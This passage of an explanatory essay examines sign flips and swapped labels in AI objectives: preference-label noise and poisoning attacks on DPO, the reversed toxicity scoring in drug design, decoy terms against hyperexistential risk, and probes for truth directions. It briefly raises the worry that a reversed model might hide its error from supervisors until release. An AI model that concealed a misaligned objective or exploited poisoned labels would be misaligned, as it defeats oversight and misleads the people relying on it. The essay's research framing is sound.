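Swapped labels can produce the same reversed model without any sign error in the code. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

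σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swapping the winner and loser of every pair flips the sign of the difference inside the brackets, so the reward that best fits the swapped data is −r. The KL penalty still works normally, and training moves the policy toward ρ exp(−r/β), as in OpenAI's accident.

Partial flips are more common. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models them with the same mixture as a partly swapped weather archive. If 90% of people prefer A and one label in five is flipped, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reaches a similar result for a simple linear model with symmetric data, where flipping fewer than half the labels at random weakens the learned preferences without changing their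 direction.

In practice, models get worse well before that point. Luo and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 preference pairs, after randomly swapping some of the labels. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't fit a separate reward model. A separate model acting as judge compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate would be a tie. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels swapped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

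Xu and colleagues made the swaps depend on features of the answers, such as their length, because real labelers make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on two datasets. HH_Golden has a large quality gap between the better and worse answers, and UltraFeedback has a smaller one. The accuracy column below shows how often the model ranked the better answer higher. The win rate compares the model's answers with those it gave before preference training.

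| Labels swapped | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

On HH_Golden, swapping a tenth of the labels made the model's writing worse than before training, though it still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, its ranking accuracy fell almost to chance, but its writing got only slightly worse. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much the model's behaviour will change.

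It also matters which labels are wrong. Suppose labelers usually prefer accurate answers, but choose the flattering answer whenever flattery and accuracy conflict. Only those labels are wrong, and they may be a small minority, but every label is consistent with a preference for flattery. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically. If the wrong labels are exactly those on which the correct ranking and a wrong one disagree, the data support the wrong ranking, and a repair that starts from that ranking stays near it.

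An attacker can choose such a pattern deliberately. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies attackers who swap a limited number of labels to steer a model towards a chosen target. In the simplified models it analyses, swapping a pair shifts each training step by a fixed amount, which depends on how different the two answers are. A defender can calculate that amount in advance without knowing which labels are wrong, and discard the pairs that could do the most damage. However, this also discards good data, and the paper's general bound on the total error is no smaller than the worst damage an undefended system would suffer. The benefit therefore depends on which pairs the attacker swaps. Discarding pairs helped most when the swaps were concentrated on the most influential ones.

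Other repairs estimate which labels to distrust. Xu and colleagues' method learns how the chance of a mistake varies with the answers. On HH_Golden, it kept ranking accuracy at 98.8% with two fifths of the labels swapped. The flips were easier to find because they came from the same family of patterns that the method is designed to detect. However, Xu and colleagues withheld some of the relevant features from it. Luo and colleagues give each label its own reliability weight, from 1 for trusted to 0 for reversed. With their method, the win rate stayed between 53% and 55% at all three levels of swapping.

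These gains don't require finding every swapped label, which is impossible with one label per pair. If 90% of people prefer A and a labeler picks B, the labeler may belong to the other 10%. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew this split exactly, and thought the label equally likely to be swapped or correct, would misjudge whether it was swapped one time in ten. In their language model experiment, the method flagged only about 30% of the swapped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones.

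The weights alone also cannot show whether the whole dataset is reversed because, as Luo and colleagues note, reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Their method chooses between the two versions by penalizing distrust, which assumes that most labels are right. If most were wrong, it would tend to "correct" the minority that were right. Anchors, which are comparisons with a known right answer, can settle the direction. A few comparisons between a helpful answer and an insult would expose a dataset with every label swapped, but not a labeler who goes wrong only when accuracy and flattery conflict.

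### A deliberate reversal in drug design

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had deliberately reversed part of a value objective in software that proposes molecules for new medicines. Its scoring normally rewards useful biological activity and penalises predicted toxicity, but they turned the penalty into a reward. The software produced 40,000 candidates in six hours, according to Suuberg's *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (2022), which cites their paper for the figure. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the work began as a thought experiment about deliberately optimising for harm.

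*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods in cancer research, stresses that nobody synthesised or tested the molecules. The experiment therefore showed that the software was easy to redirect and found candidates quickly, but not that the candidates were as toxic as predicted.

The drug-design experiment is also limited evidence about accidents. The researchers chose which term to reverse and left the rest of the scoring intact, so the search still worked. A random sign error might have reversed the activity term instead and produced a list of useless molecules. OpenAI's bug left the equivalent part of its system, the model's fluency, intact only by chance. The experiment doesn't show how often harmful reversals happen by mistake or how long one would go unnoticed.

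The toxicity predictor was a forecaster trained to match facts about molecules, and reversing the value objective didn't make it any less accurate. Its accuracy made the reversed search effective. A predictor's epistemic objective can therefore be intact while another part of the system uses its predictions with the wrong sign.

### Leaving the worst outcomes undescribed

If the sign of a toxicity penalty is flipped, a search that was avoiding toxicity will seek it instead. Yudkowsky's principle of hyperexistential separation applies the same reasoning to human values as a whole. He uses "hyperexistential" for risks of outcomes worse than everyone dying quickly. Few objectives would lead to such outcomes, because a system pursuing most simple goals without regard for people would only kill them. A full description of human values could, because it also identifies what people most dread, and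 a system with a flipped sign would pursue that. The description would also give anyone trying to blackmail the system an effective threat.

He suggests that the designers could add a decoy to the objective, a term that ranks something harmless as the worst possible event, such as a particular meaningless code written on a piece of paper. A system with a flipped sign would then fill the universe with those pieces of paper. People would still die, but nobody would suffer the fate that the rest of the objective ranks as worst.

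Yudkowsky thinks a capable system would undo this protection. It could work out that the only reason anyone would write the code is that its objective mentions the code, so the easiest way to prevent the supposed catastrophe would be to leave the mention out of its successor's objective. One repair is to choose an event that would happen occasionally anyway, so that deleting the mention would not prevent it. The designers would then have to weight the term so that the system put a little effort into preventing the event and nearly all its effort into its real work.

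A decoy also protects against only some sign errors. In the objective V + W, V describes human values and W is the decoy. If the sign of the whole sum flips, the system pursues the decoy. But if only V flips, the objective becomes −V + W, and the system avoids the decoy and pursues outcomes people dread.

Another idea from discussions on LessWrong is to multiply the objective by a switch. Let U run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and let X be a trivial feature of the world that the system can set to 1 or −1. A system that maximises XU sets X to 1 and makes U as high as possible. If the sign flips, it sets X to −1 and still makes U as high as possible. The switch doesn't protect against swapped labels, which could replace U with 1 − U and lead the system to make U as low as possible.

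Yudkowsky prefers to leave the worst outcomes undescribed in an early system. The system would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects that its operators have not approved. He would also rule out the goal of learning all human values, since that goal contains enough information to work them out. He allows a possible exception for systems that learn from examples, as long as the people labeling the examples give death and anything worse the same "bad" label.

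The three continuations show what a shared label buys and what it costs. Suppose the reward cannot go below 0, so that explicit text scores the same as neutral text:

| Policy | Cheerful | Neutral | Explicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended, with the floor | 91.7% | 8.1% | 0.2% |
| Reversed, with the floor | 16.9% | 81.0% | 2.1% |

With the floor, the explicit continuation appears 2% of the time after a reversal, instead of 90%. But when the sign is correct, it appears about once in 500 attempts, compared with once in nearly 200,000 without the floor. A system that scores the worst outcome the same as a mediocre one will not favor it after a sign error, but will not take special care to avoid it otherwise. OpenAI's instructions instead singled out explicit text as especially bad, which helped the model avoid it until the sign flipped.

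A scoring rule for forecasts already has this protection, but a broader epistemic objective may not. A system that rewards truthful answers about medicine or war must be able to identify false ones, and it may also be able to identify which of those would do the most damage. The reversed objective doesn't reward that damage, but any other part of the system that does could use this information.

### Whether anyone would notice

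In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, the LessWrong user Anirandis asked whether OpenAI's accident made such a catastrophe more plausible. The replies are mostly reassuring. Developers already know about sign errors and look for them. A flipped sign leads to the worst outcome only if the system has an accurate description of human values and nearly everything else about it works. One commenter argued that developers would switch such a system off, as OpenAI had done, because the system could not learn fast enough to stop them. Another thought that checks during development would keep a system with a reversed reward from gaining control, and doubted that anyone would hand the economy to a single network trained by reinforcement learning.

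OpenAI's accident supports part of this. Anyone who read a page of the model's output would have known something was wrong, and the model was never released. But nobody stopped the run, which finished while the researchers slept. The harm was small because the model could only write text.

The argument about learning speed is strongest for a system that learns from scratch, since a reversed reward would also disrupt its early learning. GPT-2 had learned to write before it received any reward, so the reversed reward only redirected that skill. Today's language models also learn most of what they know before they are trained with rewards. A more capable model could therefore start a reversed run with a good understanding of the people supervising it. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* raises the worry that such a system might hide the error until its release. To do so,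 however, the model would have to want to be released, and a reversed reward does not by itself create that motive.

Testing before release also misses errors introduced later. Suppose a deployed assistant keeps learning from customer feedback, and an engineer changes a database so that 1 means "complaint" instead of "thanks". If nobody updates the training code, the assistant starts learning to earn complaints. Customers would probably notice soon, but by then the assistant would already be acting on the reversed objective with real customers.

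### How much of the harm comes from the objective

The third premise in the case for epistemic objectives was that reversed reports do less harm than reversed goals. A fair test has to put both systems in the same situation.

Suppose a storm may overfill a reservoir tonight. Opening the gates early wastes £1 million of water. Keeping them shut costs £20 million if the storm comes and nothing if it doesn't, so opening is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a storm exceeds 5%. Two systems with reversed objectives both have the true probability of a storm. The first forecasts the storm under a reversed Brier score, and an operator who trusts the forecast picks the action that looks cheaper. The second controls the gates itself and maximises the expected cost.

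| True chance of a storm | Right choice | Reversed forecast | Reversed goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | Open, £1m | Reports 0%, gates stay shut, £14m | Gates stay shut, £14m |
| 20% | Open, £1m | Reports 100%, gates open, £1m | Gates stay shut, £4m |
| 2% | Keep shut, £0.4m | Reports 100%, gates open, £1m | Gates open, £1m |

The two systems do the same damage on the most dangerous night. The system with the reversed goal does more damage only when the chance of a storm is 20%, because the false forecast then happens to lead the operator to the right choice. The forecaster's objective is to be as wrong as possible about the storm, which doesn't always lead to the most damaging decision.

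The gap becomes much larger if the gates can also release all the water at once, which floods the valley and costs £100 million whatever the weather. The reversed controller does this every night. The reversed forecaster cannot cause it, because an operator who wants to keep costs down would never choose it, however likely a storm was. More generally, a reversed goal can select actions that would be wrong under every probability, and a false probability cannot lead a sensible reader to those actions. This assumes that the forecast doesn't change the event itself, which is reasonable for storms but not for bank runs.

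So the third premise is correct about what the two systems aim at, but how much they differ in practice depends on what each system can do. A controller that can only open the gates early or keep them shut cannot cause the £100 million outcome. OpenAI's model could do even less, and reversing its values produced nothing worse than offensive text. A reversed forecast can also do more damage than a reversed controller if enough people rely on it. If a hundred dams like this one follow the same false forecast on a night with a 70% chance of a storm, the expected cost is £1.4 billion, while a reversed controller at one dam can cause at most £100 million in damage.

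The limit on the harm false forecasts can do also depends on the operator knowing what each action does. A system trained for general truthfulness answers questions about consequences as well as probabilities. If its objective is reversed, it can tell the operator that releasing all the water at once is safe and has no drawbacks. An operator who acts on that answer will flood the valley, just as the reversed controller would.

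## Whether coherence gives a reversal away

Rain gauges, outcome records and alert readers can reveal a reversal because they provide something outside the system to compare it with. An easier check would use only the system's own outputs and test whether they are consistent with each other. Probabilities are called coherent if they obey the rules of probability theory, and decision theory has similar rules for preferences. A reversal can make probabilities incoherent, but it never makes preferences incoherent. This is an advantage for epistemic objectives, although some reversed forecasts are still coherent.

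### Reversed preferences break no rules

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. They set out four axioms for consistent preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
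- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) give a formal version of the result in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*. The four axioms are necessary and sufficient for an expected utility function to exist, which means that an agent satisfies all four exactly when it acts as if it maximises the average of some number U assigned to outcomes.

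A sign flip replaces U with −U. Since −U also assigns a number to every outcome, an agent that maximises the average of −U satisfies the axioms too. Checking the axioms one by one confirms this. For example, preferences that rank L, M and N in that order are still transitive when the order is reversed.

In the example based on OpenAI's accident, the rewards are 1 for cheerful text, 0 for neutral text and −3 for explicit text. A system that maximises the average reward is indifferent between neutral text and a gamble with a 75% chance of cheerful text and a 25% chance of explicit text. With the signs flipped, the rewards are −1, 0 and 3, and the system is still indifferent between the two. An auditor who asked only where the system was indifferent would get identical answers from both versions. Asking which of two kinds of text it prefers would separate the versions, but the auditor would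 already have to know the right answer to tell which version was reversed.

### Reversed probabilities contradict one another

Coherence restricts probabilities more than it restricts preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three axioms. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. A tautology, a sentence true by logic alone, has probability 1. If two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The second axiom fixes which end of the scale means "true". The preference axioms have no equivalent, because they don't require any particular outcome to be the best.

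Suppose a forecaster considers four possible worlds for tomorrow. It gives probability 0.45 to rain and wind, 0.35 to rain only, 0.15 to wind only and 0.05 to neither. Its belief in any sentence is the total probability of the worlds where that sentence is true, so it gives rain probability 0.80 and wind 0.60. The table shows these beliefs and what the forecaster would report after each of four reversals.

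| Sentence | Belief | Every probability replaced by 1 − p | Brier score reversed for each sentence | Brier score reversed over the four worlds | Rain and wind records swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rain and wind | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Rain or wind | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Rain or no rain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

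Replacing every probability with its complement makes "rain and wind" more likely than "rain", which is impossible, because every day with rain and wind is a day with rain. It also gives "rain or no rain" a probability of 0.

Such a contradiction exposes the forecaster to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the forecaster's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Here a bookmaker sells the forecaster a £1 bet on "rain and wind" for 55p and buys from it a £1 bet on rain for 20p. The forecaster is now 35p down. The loss stays at 35p if it rains with wind, because the two bets cancel, or if it stays dry, because neither bet pays. If it rains without wind, the forecaster also owes £1 and loses £1.35 in total. The Dutch book theorem shows that such a set of bets exists whenever probabilities break the axioms.

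Philosophers dispute what this proves about rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an incoherent bettor can refuse to bet, and that if the bookmaker takes the opposite side of every bet, the bettor is sure to gain. Alan Hájek uses the name "Czech Book" for the mirror-image argument that people ought to be incoherent. These objections matter less to an auditor, who wants to know whether the reports contradict one another and doesn't have to decide whether contradiction is irrational.

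A more important point in the same entry is that a person may reasonably be unsure about a complicated logical truth, even though any probability below 1 for it is incoherent. So incoherence alone does not show that a forecaster is reversed. The sign of reversal is a more specific pattern, in which the forecaster gives obvious tautologies a probability of 0 and never rates two claims joined by "and" as less likely than either claim alone.

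A tautology can even reveal the size of a partial flip, because its correct probability is 1. If a forecaster gives "rain or no rain" a probability of 0.9, one in ten of the verdicts it learned from was wrong, and a reader can use that error rate to correct its other reports without checking weather records. This works if the errors are random and affect tautologies as often as other sentences.

The check needs sentences with the right logical connections. An auditor who asked only about single events and their negations would find nothing wrong, because each pair of reversed probabilities still adds up to 1. For example, beliefs of 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for no rain become 0.2 and 0.8.

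Whether a system gives probabilities or rankings also matters more than whether it deals with facts or values. An ethics adviser that reversed its probability for every moral claim would reject "this lie is wrong or it is not wrong", and so would fail the coherence test. A reward model that ranks summaries by accuracy has an epistemic objective, but it produces only an ordering, so its reversal is as consistent as any other reversed ranking.

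### Reversals that stay coherent

Flipping the sign of the Brier score pushes each report to 0 or 1. If the software scores every sentence separately, the forecaster can report 0 for rain, 0 for wind and 1 for "rain and wind", which is a worse contradiction than reports on complementary events produce.

If the software scores all four worlds together, the contradiction disappears. The forecaster must now divide a total probability of 1 among the worlds, and the reversed score rewards the largest expected squared error. Certainty in a world with probability q has an expected error of 2(1 − q), which is 1.10 for rain and wind, 1.30 for rain only, 1.70 for wind only and 1.90 for neither. The forecaster therefore reports neither with certainty. Its other reports follow from that one, so they are consistent with one another but badly wrong, as the table's fifth column shows.

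A cleverer set of questions would not help. By the converse Dutch book theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, no finite set of bets at coherent odds guarantees a loss. A language model's probabilities for its next token are also coherent, because the model's final step makes them add up to 1 whatever its training rewarded, including a reversed score. That step does not make the model's answers to separate questions consistent, so they could still contradict one another.

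A label flip can also stay coherent, depending on where it happens. Suppose the weather archive has one column for rain and one for wind, and both are reversed before software uses them to work out whether longer sentences are true. A day with rain and wind is then recorded as a day with neither, and a day with only rain as a day with only wind. The forecaster learns probabilities of 0.05 for rain and wind, 0.15 for rain only, 0.35 for wind only and 0.45 for neither. These probabilities are coherent and could be correct for a town with different weather. But if the columns are correct and a later step reverses the truth value of each sentence, the forecaster learns the complements of the true probabilities and contradicts itself.

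### A liar in English, or an honest speaker of something else

The complements and the swapped records differ only where the table's sentences contain "and" or "or". One column has 0.55 for "rain and wind" and 0.05 for "rain or wind", and the other has these values reversed. The tautology, "rain or no rain", likewise changes places with "rain and no rain". This follows from De Morgan's law, by which denying "rain and wind" amounts to saying "no rain or no wind". Swapping true with false therefore leaves logic intact as long as "and" also changes places with "or".

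This can make sense of the incoherent forecaster. Suppose that in its language "rain" means no rain, "wind" means no wind, "and" means or, and "or" means and, while "not" keeps its usual meaning. Its 0.55 for "rain and wind" is then the probability it assigns to a day without rain or without wind. Under this dictionary all its reports are coherent and honest. *Negation, Duality and Opacity* (Simons, 2002) discusses Wittgenstein's remark that the signs "p" and "~p" can mean the same thing, and the forecaster is an example of this.

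The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that anyone interpreting a wholly unknown language must apply a principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence, by which interpreters assume that a speaker's beliefs are consistent with one another, and a principle of correspondence, by which they assume that the speaker is mostly right about the surroundings. In a passage quoted by Lander University (2005), Davidson says that we have to see others as much like ourselves in "overall coherence and correctness".

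If the forecaster is a thorough liar, the reports are inconsistent and wrong about the weather when read as English, but consistent and right when read with the other dictionary. An interpreter who applied charity and knew nothing else about the speaker should therefore choose the second reading, and would never learn that there had been a reversal. David Lewis took a similar position in *Languages and Language* (1975), where he held that a population uses a language when its members have a convention of being truthful in it and trusting one another. Inveterate liars have no such convention, so in his view they are not using the language they seem to be lying in.

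Somebody who reads "rain 20%", leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked has still been misled, because readers of an English forecast understand its words by their own convention. The second dictionary also gives some sentences strange meanings. "Exactly two of these three towns will have rain" would have to mean that any number of them except two will. An interpreter who prefers simple dictionaries therefore has some reason to conclude that the speaker is using English and getting everything backwards. But the reports alone fit both readings, so that conclusion relies on a preference for simplicity and on knowing how other people talk.

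### Searching for truth without labels

AI researchers had the same problem when they tried to read a language model's knowledge from its internal state. Before a model produces a word, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates true statements from false ones. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on coherence rather than on the model's answers, which might be false, or on human labels, which might be mistaken.

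It begins with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers record the activations for both versions. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the final word doesn't give the two groups away. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as its input, converts each version into a probability of being true:

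p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the adjusted list of activations, θ and b are the numbers to be learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Writing p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe trained on it alone could output 0.5 for everything. The second term prevents this by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. The method still needs the first term, because the second is also zero when the probe gives both versions a probability of 0.

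Neither term shows which answer is true. Changing θ to −θ and b to −b turns every probability p into 1 − p. If p⁺ and p⁻ already add up to 1, this swaps them, which leaves both terms unchanged. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, and so do 0.1 and 0.9. If the pair does not add up to 1, the losses can differ, but for reasons unrelated to truth. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, while their complements, 0.1 and 0.8, have a lower loss of 0.02 only because they add up to less than 1.

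Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions, average accuracy was 71.2% for the method, 67.2% for asking the models directly, and 83.7% for a probe trained with correct labels. But the researchers scored each test set under both possible directions and kept the better result. Identifying the more accurate direction requires some correct answers, so the researchers used those answers to determine the sign, which the method had left open.

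Later work handled the problem in much the same way. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) calls it "sign ambiguity" and reverses any probe that does worse than chance on labelled examples. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) calls the extra step "truth-disambiguation". It also suggests that the consistency loss may not matter much, because standard methods applied to the same pairs of answers achieve much of the same result. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) still lists choosing the sign as a separate requirement for methods that use no labels.

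A few labels are enough to determine the probe's sign. If a correctly oriented probe is right on 71.2% of questions, choosing its direction from a single question with a known answer gives the wrong direction 29% of the time. A majority vote over eleven such questions reduces that to about 7%, assuming that the probe's errors are independent. These labels are used only to choose between two directions, whereas a supervised probe needs labels to find the pattern in the first place.

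In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a method that could in principle avoid labels altogether. If the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia" into different groups, one statement must be true and the other false, even if nobody knows which. Joining them with "and" produces a falsehood, and joining them with "or" produces a truth, so the group that the "and" sentence falls into is the false one. The same difference between "and" and "or" exposes the forecaster's complements. The De Morgan swap is less of a threat here because the researchers write the sentences in ordinary English. But the method depends on the model working out whether the combined sentence is true and on the probe reading the result correctly.

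### Truth directions under "not" and "and"

A linear probe for truth finds a direction in the space of activations, called a truth direction, and rates a statement as truer the further it lies along that direction. To test whether the direction tracks truth, researchers can train a probe on simple labeled statements and apply it to negated or combined ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

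Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics, including cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model. They succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. Success required only an average AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. The type of probe made little difference in the stronger models, so the improvement seems to come from the models themselves. When the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, AUROC on plain statements fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had been detecting something the model had learned.

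Language models process text in a series of layers, and the truth direction can reverse between them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time, and performance recovered only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues explain this by separating two directions, one that tracks truth with or without a "not" and one that reverses when a "not" appears. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, against about 10% for the other. The two were equal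 by layer 12, and in deeper layers the direction that ignores "not" accounted for more.

Reversing the verdicts would repair an AUROC near 0, just as it repairs a full label flip. The early probes seem to detect the association between Paris and France but ignore the "not", so they rank "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Australia". Unlike a reversal of every answer, this error breaks the rules for negation. If Paris is more likely to be in France than in Australia, "not in France" must be less likely than "not in Australia". An auditor could notice the inconsistency without knowing where Paris is. But an auditor who set the probe's sign using only plain statements, and never tested negated ones, would trust its reversed rankings of negated statements.

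Training can also change which way the direction points. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes trained on simple statements to negated ones in two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. It measured the gap between the scores of true and false statements relative to their spread. Before fine-tuning, the gap was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, so true statements tended to score lower than false ones. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the gap was 0.69 and 3.05. The models' own answers, which had almost always been "False", also improved. Ordinary training corrected a reversed reading in this case, but a sign fixed at one stage of training may be wrong at another, so developers would need to recheck their anchors after each stage.

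The direction also depends on the wording around a statement. Poulis and colleagues compared statements on their own with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, probes trained on the two versions pointed in almost perpendicular directions, and probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers when it was present. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) had already found that truth directions are sensitive to context. These changes occurred under neutral wording, so they don't show what happens when someone instructs a model to deceive.

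Results for "and" are more encouraging for the label-free method. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues' probes carried over from single statements to pairs joined by "and" on every topic, and to pairs joined by "or", though less well on three topics. Poulis and colleagues found that probes from a later layer worked on two facts joined by "and". But both studies used labels to train their probes, and AUROC compares combined sentences only with one another. Choosing a sign without labels is a harder test, because the probe must also place combined sentences correctly relative to single statements.

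The probes performed much worse when checking a sentence required counting or several steps of arithmetic. Poulis and colleagues trained one probe on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". Its AUROC was only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The models tested had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. In these models, though, a sign that was right for simple facts was little help in judging claims that took several steps to work out.

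## Whether behaviour alone shows which way an objective points

Consistency checks cannot expose a reversed ranking, and they miss some reversed forecasts. Watching a person or system for longer often doesn't solve this. An observer who sees only choices cannot tell a person who wants something from one who hates it but always chooses against their own preferences. Honest people may also be indistinguishable from a group who all say the opposite of what they think, if their reports are the only evidence.

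### Choosing the best or choosing the worst

Suppose Ana chooses between tea and coffee every morning and always takes tea. The obvious explanation is that she likes tea better and picks what she likes. Another is that she likes coffee better and picks what she likes less. The second sounds absurd, but it predicts her behaviour equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for programs that infer what people want from their behaviour. Such programs usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as offering more for a box of chocolates after thinking about an unrelated high number. A program that allows for these mistakes has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a number to each action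 in each situation, and the planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete rule for what to do. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Every planner has a negative, −p, which treats each reward as its opposite:

−p(R) = p(−R)

If p picks the action with the highest reward, −p picks the one with the lowest. Giving the negative planner the negative reward function cancels the two minus signs:

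−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Here are three explanations of Ana's mornings:

| Pair | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (p, R) | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Tea |
| (−p, −R) | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Tea |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards | Tea |

A robot built to maximise Ana's reward would bring her tea under the first explanation and coffee under the second. Under the third it would have no reason to bring her anything.

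Observing more of Ana's choices doesn't show which explanation is right. If she also takes coffee over water, the first explanation ranks tea above coffee above water, while the second reverses that ranking and has her take the drink she ranks lower each time. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. Asking Ana doesn't help either, because speaking is an action, and the second explanation also reproduces everything she says about tea.

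They also show that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. A robot that knew only Ana's behaviour could therefore do very badly. Whatever it did, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible one under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not settle the sign

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They state in Proposition 4 that (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R) in any reasonable programming language, because a short instruction turns one into the other. In Ana's case the two programs can be the same length, because code that finds the lowest number is as long as code that finds the highest, and a list of penalties is as long as a list of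 rewards.

Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost, while economists describe a shopper as maximising utility. Both descriptions work as long as each planner minimises its costs or maximises its utility. But if a program extracts the costs and gives them to a robot that maximises them, the robot's objective has a flipped sign, even though the original description of the behaviour was accurate.

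The indifferent pair is also a problem because it contains little besides the policy itself, which makes it close to the shortest possible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer, because it has to specify human biases in detail, including why an unrelated number affects offers for chocolate more than offers for wine.

They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" that observation cannot supply. These are premises about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must already share some of these premises. Assuming that people's choices usually serve their own preferences, which is close to Davidson's principle of charity, would rule out the negative pair.

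One reply is that the same argument would undermine physics. A physicist could write the history of the universe into the initial conditions and add laws that do nothing, or start with a void and write the history into the laws. Few people think this stops physicists from finding the real laws by favouring simple theories. Likewise, if the brain contains something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may have to contain them too. The indifferent pair would then be no shorter, since it must include a program for the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the sensible explanation is longer than its rivals.

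The reply is persuasive about the indifferent pair but much weaker about the negative pair. A program that contained Ana's real reward function would still need a convention about whether high numbers were good or bad. The signs of electric charge are also arbitrary, since physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative without changing any prediction. That choice is harmless because physicists use the whole theory together, whereas a robot that serves Ana uses her reward function without her planner.

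### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Reports raise the same difficulty when nobody knows the right answers. A survey may include questions about whether people have texted while driving, or whether a restaurant was noisy. Peer prediction methods aim to encourage honest answers to such questions by paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's.

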